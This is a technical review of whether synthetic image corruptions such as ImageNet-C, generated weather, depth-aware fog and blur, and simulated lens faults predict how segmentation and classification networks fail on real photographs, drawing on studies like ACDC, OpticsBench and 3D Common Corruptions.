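The minimum distance matters because a network can learn from rare examples. In one experiment, error under impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the augmented training images contained that noise. Across 512 combinations of augmentations, a smaller distance was associated with lower error for most corruptions, and the rank correlation exceeded 0.6 for 12 of the 15. Brightness was an exception.

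Mintun and colleagues then built a new test from ten corruptions that were as unlike those in ImageNet-C as possible, and set their strengths so that an ordinary classifier made about as many errors as it did on ImageNet-C. The table gives percentage error rates for three augmentation methods. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches, AugMix blends several altered copies of a picture, and Stylized-ImageNet repaints photographs in the style of paintings to encourage reliance on shape.

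| Training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix score equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the dissimilar corruptions AugMix keeps more than half of its advantage while Patch Gaussian keeps almost none. For all the augmentation methods in this ImageNet test, error was between 0.7 and 7.3 points higher on the dissimilar corruptions than on ImageNet-C. Models whose robustness came mainly from other sources, such as a larger training set or a different design, showed no consistent increase.

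A version of the benchmark for small images includes chromatic aberration and a circular motion blur, which appears to be the same as spin blur. Training with Patch Gaussian raised the error under chromatic aberration from 42.9 to 59.5 per cent, while AugMix lowered it to 19.2 per cent. Training on one distortion can therefore make a network worse at handling another, as it did for the greyscale network under blur.

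Segmentation results support the same conclusion, though less consistently. In *Sensitivity-Informed Augmentation for Robust Segmentation*, Zheng, Clements and colleagues (2024) trained networks on images altered in 24 simple ways, including lighter and darker colour channels, rotations, blur and noise. They periodically measured how quickly the network's mIoU fell as each change grew stronger, and concentrated training on the strengths where it fell fastest. The table shows how many points of mIoU their method gained over the best existing training recipe for each dataset.

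| Dataset | Clean | Changes used in training | ImageNet-C corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | +2.0 | +6.4 | +1.1 |
| LoveDA (aerial) | −0.1 | +4.3 | +0.3 |
| Potsdam (aerial) | +0.3 | +2.6 | +0.5 |
| ADE20K | +0.3 | +1.1 | +0.1 |
| A2I2Haze (ground robot) | −0.6 | +1.4 | +2.3 |
| Synapse (CT scans) | +5.3 | +5.7 | +6.1 |
| PASCAL VOC | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.8 |

On the first four datasets, most of the gain disappears when the method is tested on ImageNet-C instead of the changes used in training, even though ImageNet-C also contains noise and blur. The robot images are an exception. The CT scans are a weaker one, because the method improved results on clean scans by almost as much, so much of that gain may have little to do with distortion. The paper also reports that its method doubled mIoU on clean Cityscapes images, but the baseline PSPNet scored only 35.7, less than half of what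 PSPNet reaches in Kamann and Rother's study.

The newest evidence is also mixed. Yang and colleagues tested *Suppress and Diversify* on the dissimilar corruptions, but only for classification. For a ResNet-50, it lowered the mean corruption error by 4.3 points on ImageNet-C and by 1.2 on the dissimilar set. For VGG19, an older network, it lowered the error by 1.9 points on ImageNet-C and by 3.5 on the dissimilar set.

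A benchmark with a public list of corruptions is therefore a fair test only of models whose developers did not prepare for that list, even indirectly. Mintun and colleagues consider Hendrycks and Dietterich's four extra corruptions too similar to the main 15 to solve this problem. They recommend treating corruptions like any other data and reserving a separate set for the final test, unlike the ones used in development. For segmentation, spin blur and realistic colour fringes would be good candidates, as the standard suites contain neither.

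## Do synthetic corruptions predict failures on real images?

A corruption benchmark could predict three things about real images: how models would rank in bad conditions, how many points each model's score would drop, and which condition would do the most damage. A manufacturer could use the last prediction to decide whether to worry more about snow or darkness.

A benchmark can rank networks correctly but be wrong about how much accuracy they lose or which conditions do the most damage. Suppose two networks both have a mIoU of 80 on clean images. They score 40 and 30 in synthetic snow, and 65 and 60 in real snow. The benchmark ranks them correctly but shows more than twice the real loss. If both then score 20 on real night images, and the benchmark contains nothing that resembles night, it also misses the more damaging condition. Most of the published evidence concerns ranking.

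### Cityscapes networks in real bad weather

For segmentation, the evidence from real images comes mainly from ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences, which Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool published in 2021. Its driving images were taken in fog, rain and snow and at night, in places similar to those in Cityscapes, so a network trained on Cityscapes can be tested on ACDC without retraining.

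Agnihotri and colleagues used ACDC to check whether the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions are a reliable proxy for real conditions. They ran Cityscapes-trained networks on ACDC and on Cityscapes validation frames corrupted at severity 3. They list 26 combinations of a design and a backbone, from U-Net and PSPNet to SegFormer, Mask2Former and InternImage. They computed Pearson correlations between the synthetic and real scores across the networks. A correlation of 1 means the scores lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

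| Synthetic score | Real score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 corruptions | ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

A network's lowest score over the 15 corruptions (GAM₃) correlated slightly better with its ACDC score than its mean score did. Synthetic and ACDC scores also correlate under other metrics, at 0.782 to 0.858 for accuracy averaged over classes and 0.688 to 0.767 for pixel accuracy.

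Synthetic tests are useful as a proxy mainly because collecting and labelling pictures in bad weather is slow and expensive, whereas anyone can run a corruption function over an existing validation set. If synthetic and real images rank models in much the same order, researchers can skip the real ones. Agnihotri and colleagues apply this conclusion only to models' relative performance, and warn that synthetic fog and brightness fail to capture real fog and night. *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, from the same group, repeats the finding with fewer reservations and counts even the weak correlations as support.

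The two papers also describe the single-corruption comparisons differently. The first compares scores on synthetic snow with scores on ACDC's snow pictures. The second appears to compare them with scores on ACDC as a whole, in which case 0.867 would mean that synthetic snow predicts performance in bad conditions generally. The first description is more specific and probably right.

With only 26 networks, these correlations are imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.53 to 0.89 for the overall correlation and −0.04 to 0.65 for fog. Both intervals assume that the networks are independent, but six of the 26 are SegFormers of different sizes and five are InternImages, so the true uncertainty is larger.

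### How much the clean score explains

Both scores in each pair are absolute mIoUs, and a network that segments well in general will tend to do well on both tests. The correlation could therefore be high even if the synthetic test did not measure robustness. To be useful, a synthetic test has to predict real scores better than the clean score does, because developers already have the clean score.

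In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2024) tested 40 networks, all trained only on Cityscapes, and correlated their clean scores with their scores on each part of ACDC. The correlations were 0.78 for fog, 0.64 for rain, 0.54 for snow and 0.39 for night. These figures are only roughly comparable with those of Agnihotri and colleagues, who tested different networks, but some of the gaps are wide. Synthetic snow, at 0.867, predicts the ranking in real snow much better than the clean score does, while synthetic fog, at 0.349, predicts the ranking in real fog much worse. Brightness, at 0.270, is no better than the clean score at predicting the ranking at night.

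The correlation between scores on synthetic fog and real fog is oddly low. If the fog corruption left images unchanged, its scores would equal the clean scores, and the correlation would be near 0.78. The actual correlation is less than half that, so the corruption seems to reorder the networks in a way that real fog does not. One possible cause is the cloudy pattern that ImageNet-C applies equally to near and far objects, which some networks may tolerate better than others.

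A partial correlation would make the comparison exact. It measures how closely the synthetic score S and the real score R move together among networks with the same clean score C:

r(S, R | C) = [ r(S, R) − r(S, C) · r(R, C) ] / √[ (1 − r(S, C)²) · (1 − r(R, C)²) ]

Agnihotri and colleagues do not report r(S, C), but the formula still limits the partial correlation. If the correlations that Loiseau and colleagues found between clean and real scores also hold for the Mannheim networks, the partial correlation for snow is at least 0.81 whatever the value of r(S, C), so scores on synthetic snow are informative about robustness. Under the same assumption, the partial correlation for fog is negative if r(S, C) exceeds 0.45, which is quite likely. Among networks with equal clean scores, a better score in synthetic fog would then weakly predict a worse score in real fog.

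The overall correlation of 0.759 is harder to judge because its interpretation depends on how strongly the clean score correlates with the score on ACDC as a whole. If that second correlation were 0.64, as it is for rain, the partial correlation would be at least 0.53. If it were 0.76 or more, the partial correlation could be zero.

Mixing old and new designs may also inflate the correlation. Of the 26 combinations, 12 use a ResNet backbone or the original U-Net, and the other 14 use newer backbones, which tend to cope better with both corruptions and real weather. If the two groups' averages differed by 3.5 times the typical spread within a group on both tests, the correlation would be 0.75 even if the two scores were unrelated within each group. The benchmark would then help someone choose between a SegFormer and a PSPNet, but not between two SegFormers. The evaluations are public, so anyone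 could compute the partial correlation and the correlation within each group.

Testing at only one severity level is another weakness, and Agnihotri and colleagues would like to see other levels tested. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a robustness benchmark for classifiers, tested ImageNet-C's contrast corruption at seven strengths. The ranking of the models changed with the strength, but a single averaged score did not show this. A correlation measured at level 3 may therefore not hold at level 1 or 5.

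The result may not extend beyond street scenes either. In *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, models' clean scores on Cityscapes and ADE20K correlate strongly, but their GAM₃ scores on the two datasets correlate only weakly. If models rank differently under the same 15 corruptions when the photographs change, a good match between corrupted and real streets is poor evidence that synthetic corruptions predict failures in kitchens or medical scans.

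### Weather from an image generator

Loiseau and colleagues also tried to replace the corruption functions with something more realistic. They used Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, and trained an add-on called ControlNet on Cityscapes images and their masks to generate street scenes that fit a given mask. They then took masks from the validation set and added a condition such as "snow" to each caption. This gave them new images that already had labels. They used no ACDC images, although Stable Diffusion's own training data presumably included many images of snow.

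The table shows how strongly each kind of test score correlates with the score on real images across the 40 networks. SDXL is a larger version of the generator. The last row uses a dataset of Indian streets instead of ACDC.

| Real condition | Clean Cityscapes | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Rain | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Snow | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
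| Night | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Indian streets | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

The generated pictures helped most where the clean score was least informative, raising the correlation at night from 0.39 to 0.85. In fog, the smaller generator did no better than the clean score. A fog simulator based on the physics of light reached a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.349 for ImageNet-C's fog, but this was only slightly better than the clean score. About 500 generated pictures were enough for a stable correlation.

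More realistic snow had no apparent advantage in ranking networks correctly. Agnihotri and colleagues note that ImageNet-C's snow looks different from real snow to a human observer, yet its correlation of 0.867 is as high as that of the generated snow.

Generated weather also lacks the main advantage of a corruption. The generator redraws the whole scene, so nobody can compare a network's masks for the same street with and without snow. The labels are less reliable too. If the generator adds a parked car where the mask has only road, a network that finds the car loses points for it. *CNS-Bench* tries to limit the first problem for classifiers by applying a generated change gradually and restricting how much the layout varies. Its images evidently have something in common with real ones, since fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on equal parts of synthetic and ordinary ImageNet images raised its accuracy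 on a dataset of real shifted photographs, with no significant decline on ImageNet itself.

### The size of the loss and the worst condition

Even a perfect correlation would not show that a benchmark predicts the size of real losses. Pearson's correlation stays the same if you halve every real score or subtract ten points from each. Checking a forecast requires the scores themselves, which Loiseau and colleagues report for four networks in snow. The last, SETR, is an early transformer-based segmentation network. The loss columns show the difference from the clean score.

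| Network | Clean | Real snow | Generated snow | Real loss | Generated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 69.5 | 36.6 | 34.4 | 32.9 | 35.1 |
| DeepLab | 80.8 | 45.0 | 40.7 | 35.8 | 40.1 |
| SegFormer | 80.9 | 57.3 | 43.9 | 23.6 | 37.0 |
| SETR | 76.9 | 61.7 | 46.5 | 15.2 | 30.4 |

The four networks rank in the same order on the generated pictures as in real snow, whereas the clean scores put SETR third instead of first. However, the drop in score on generated snow is close to the real drop only for the two weaker networks, and for SETR it is twice as large. An engineer who required a score of at least 55 would have rejected all four networks based on the generated pictures, although two of them reach that score in real snow.

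ImageNet-C's snow probably exaggerates the damage from real snow even more. Xception-71 kept 24 per cent of its clean score in the synthetic snow, averaged over the five severity levels, while the DeepLab network in the table kept 56 per cent in real snow. The comparison is rough because the networks differ and the strongest synthetic levels are deliberately extreme.

ACDC also mixes the effect of weather with other differences. Its images show different streets from the Cityscapes images, in different light and probably through a different camera, so some of the drop from 80.8 to 45.0 would remain without the snow.

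The benchmark does worst at identifying the most damaging condition. On ACDC's real images, night is far harder than snow. Loiseau and colleagues report night scores for the best network of each design: 16.3 for DeepLabv3+, 30.6 for SegFormer, 37.3 for SETR and 40.2 for Segmenter, another transformer. In ImageNet-C the order is reversed, since snow is among the most damaging corruptions for the older Cityscapes networks and brightness, which Agnihotri and colleagues pair with night, is one of the mildest.

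ImageNet-C is a poor guide to failures at night, mostly because none of its 15 corruptions imitates the combined effects of darkness, sensor noise, glare from headlights and blur from longer exposures. Its brightness function only makes a picture lighter. Averaging over the 15 corruptions doesn't make up for this gap. A manufacturer who used the suite to decide what to fix first would work on snow and neglect darkness.

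### The dispute over classifiers

The debate over whether synthetic tests predict real failures is older in image classification, where sceptics have a stronger case than in segmentation. Taori and colleagues made the best-known sceptical argument in 2020, after testing 204 ImageNet classifiers. Loiseau and colleagues summarise its conclusion as little to no transfer of robustness from synthetic to natural shifts.

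Taori and colleagues dealt directly with the problem of clean accuracy. Better classifiers do better on almost any test, so they first fitted a curve that predicts a model's accuracy on a shifted dataset from its accuracy on the ordinary one. They then counted only what exceeded the prediction, which they called effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted data − accuracy predicted from clean accuracy

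By this measure, methods that helped against synthetic noise or blur usually did little for real photographs from a shifted distribution. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets. A raw correlation like the 0.759 for Cityscapes and ACDC would not meet this standard because it doesn't include the same correction.

However, most of the real photographs in that study did not contain blur, noise or bad weather. They included a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set and pictures of household objects in unusual positions. There is no obvious reason why a network that tolerates noise should also recognise a chair lying on its side. The study is therefore strong evidence against treating a corruption score as a measure of general robustness, but much weaker evidence against using synthetic blur to predict performance under real blur.

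Hendrycks and colleagues replied in 2021 with *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They collected several new sets of real images, including one of blurry photographs, and found that methods that lowered error on ImageNet-C's artificial blurs also lowered it on the real ones. They concluded that gains on artificial benchmarks can transfer to real images, depending on the kind of shift. Loiseau and colleagues agree with Taori's group that realism matters, but argue that image generators can now supply enough of it for useful tests.

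This dispute requires evidence of how real scores change when someone deliberately improves the synthetic ones, and segmentation has some. Yang and colleagues' training method helped every network on corrupted Cityscapes frames, but its gains on ACDC were generally smaller and less consistent. For object detection, Sayed and Brostow's centred blur kernels likewise helped much less on real blurred photographs than under severe synthetic blur. Both cases suggest that gains on synthetic corruptions transfer to real images but shrink. The correlation across existing networks is also not guaranteed to hold for future ones, because a developer who trains on corruptions similar to those in the test can raise the synthetic score without raising the real one.

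### Depth and movement

Real fog, focus and movement affect near and far objects differently, while the functions in ImageNet-C treat them alike. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* introduces 20 corruptions, most of which use the geometry of the scene. For fog, it uses the standard optical formula:

I = R · t + A · (1 − t), with t = exp(−β · d)

Real fog reduces the contrast of distant objects more than that of near ones. When the fog's attenuation coefficient, β, is 0.03 per metre, a car 10 metres away keeps 74 per cent of its contrast and a car 100 metres away keeps 5 per cent. ImageNet-C's synthetic fog does not account for distance, so it leaves both cars with the same share of their contrast.

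To simulate defocus, the program splits the scene into layers by distance, keeps one layer sharp, blurs the others according to their distance from it, and recombines the layers. To simulate motion blur, it turns the picture into a cloud of points in space, moves a virtual camera through it, fills the gaps that open behind objects, and averages the views. One of its motion blurs moves the camera forwards. This is the counterpart of zoom blur, but the two differ greatly.

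The severe losses under zoom blur, including those of Segment Anything, come from settings that ordinary daytime driving would hardly ever reach. When a camera moves forwards by m metres, an object Z metres away appears larger by a factor of Z / (Z − m). A car at 50 km/h covers 0.28 metres during a 1/50-second exposure. At 700 pixels from the centre of the frame, an object 6 metres away then leaves a 34-pixel streak, and an object 60 metres away leaves a 3-pixel streak. Zoom blur at level 5 of ImageNet-C enlarges everything by a factor of up to 1.30, which gives both objects a 210-pixel streak. The car would have to travel at about 250 km/h to produce that streak on the nearer object.

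The depth-aware functions are limited because they need distances, which most photographs lack. The program can estimate them with MiDaS, a network that predicts depth from a single picture. The correlation between errors on pictures made with predicted depth and errors on pictures made with true depth was 0.90 for focus on near objects, 0.78 for fog and 0.69 for focus on far objects.

The evidence that these corruptions are realistic is also indirect. The team compared its defocused images with 200 made in Adobe After Effects, a commercial graphics program, rather than with photographs. One network's errors on the two sets correlated at 0.80, clearly higher than for ImageNet-C's defocus blur. That network predicted surface orientation, not segmentation masks. The correlation was also calculated across images for a single network, so it shows that the two programs make the same images difficult,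 but not that they would rank networks in the same order.

The paper does compare rankings for ImageNet classifiers, and the general trend is similar under both suites, though some differences between models shrink or disappear. ANT, a training method that adds noise chosen to be difficult for the network, beats AugMix on ImageNet-C, but the two perform about equally under the depth-aware corruptions. Adding DeepAugment to AugMix also helps less under these corruptions than on ImageNet-C.

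*SemSegBench & DetecBench* extends the comparison to 61 object detectors on COCO. The detectors' mean scores under the 15 flat corruptions correlate very strongly with their mean scores under the depth-aware ones, so the two suites rank the detectors in nearly the same order. But the detectors fail almost completely under depth-aware fog and both depth-aware motion blurs, though they score reasonably well under most other corruptions. A developer could therefore use the flat suite to choose a detector, but would badly misjudge how well it handles movement.

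That near-total failure may come partly from settings that are too strong or from errors in the estimated depth. The paper describes these three corruptions as very realistic, but the comparison includes no real fog or movement. The group plans to add the depth-aware corruptions to its segmentation benchmark.

### Lens faults

ACDC varies the weather and lighting but contains no controlled lens faults. Its correlations therefore provide no evidence about chromatic aberration, and they provide evidence about radial blur only through any movement in its images. The mild effect of PSF blur in the Cityscapes baseline does not provide the missing evidence. Kamann and Rother's journal article calls this blur a real-world corruption, but they computed it from a lens model.

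The best evidence that realistic lens blur changes rankings comes from classification. For OpticsBench, Müller and colleagues built blur kernels for four groups of lens errors: astigmatism, coma, trefoil, and defocus combined with spherical aberration. The kernels differ between red, green and blue, so they add colour fringes as well as blur. At each of five levels, the team matched the kernels' overall size to that of ImageNet-C's disk-shaped blur kernel, judging the match by how much contrast survives in fine patterns and how similar two test charts looked after blurring. The remaining differences should come mostly from the kernels' shape and colour.

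They tested 70 networks on about a million blurred ImageNet pictures. At the strongest level of astigmatism, a standard ResNet-50 lost almost 65 points of accuracy, while a version trained with DeepAugment lost 52. The gap in accuracy between the disk kernel and a lens kernel varied from network to network. The networks' rankings also differed between kernels, as measured by Kendall's tau, which counts how many pairs of networks keep their order. The paper concludes that disk-shaped blur is only a weak proxy for real lens blur.

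In Peng and colleagues' cell study, four lens errors of equal strength lowered a Mask R-CNN's score by similar amounts. That result is compatible with a change in ranking, because other networks can still lose different amounts under different kernels, and only a comparison of many networks would reveal the change.

OpticsBench doesn't establish whether synthetic corruptions predict segmentation failures on real images, because it tests only classifiers. It also uses images just 224 pixels wide and applies the same blur kernel across each image, whereas the blur from a real lens varies across the frame. Müller and colleagues say that real lenses produce smaller blurs than their strongest kernels, so the measured accuracy losses are an upper bound for a whole image. However, they say that losses could be just as large for a distant pedestrian only tens of pixels tall. This makes the test more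 relevant to driving scenes than its settings suggest.

*Towards Universal Computational Aberration Correction in Photographic Cameras* (2026), a benchmark for programs that remove lens faults, simulates realistic lens faults on full pictures because manufacturing the many lenses needed would be impractical. To check the simulation, the team compared simulated pictures with photographs taken through a real single-lens system, at several positions in the frame. Both showed similar faults, including colour fringes. This is more direct evidence of realism than the After Effects comparison provides for 3D Common Corruptions, because it uses real photographs as the reference. However, the check covered only one simple lens, and it compared how the pictures look without testing how a segmentation model behaves on them.

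A direct test would photograph the same labelled scenes through a good lens and several poor ones, then run many segmentation networks on each set. Aligning the pictures would take some work, because lenses also differ in radial distortion. The same networks could then run on the good pictures with two kinds of simulated damage, one using a fixed colour shift and a disk blur, and the other using kernels computed from the design of each poor lens. Comparing the simulated and real results would show how well each simulation predicts the networks' ranking, the size of their losses and which fault is worst. It could also show how much the simulated scores improve predictions over the clean scores alone.
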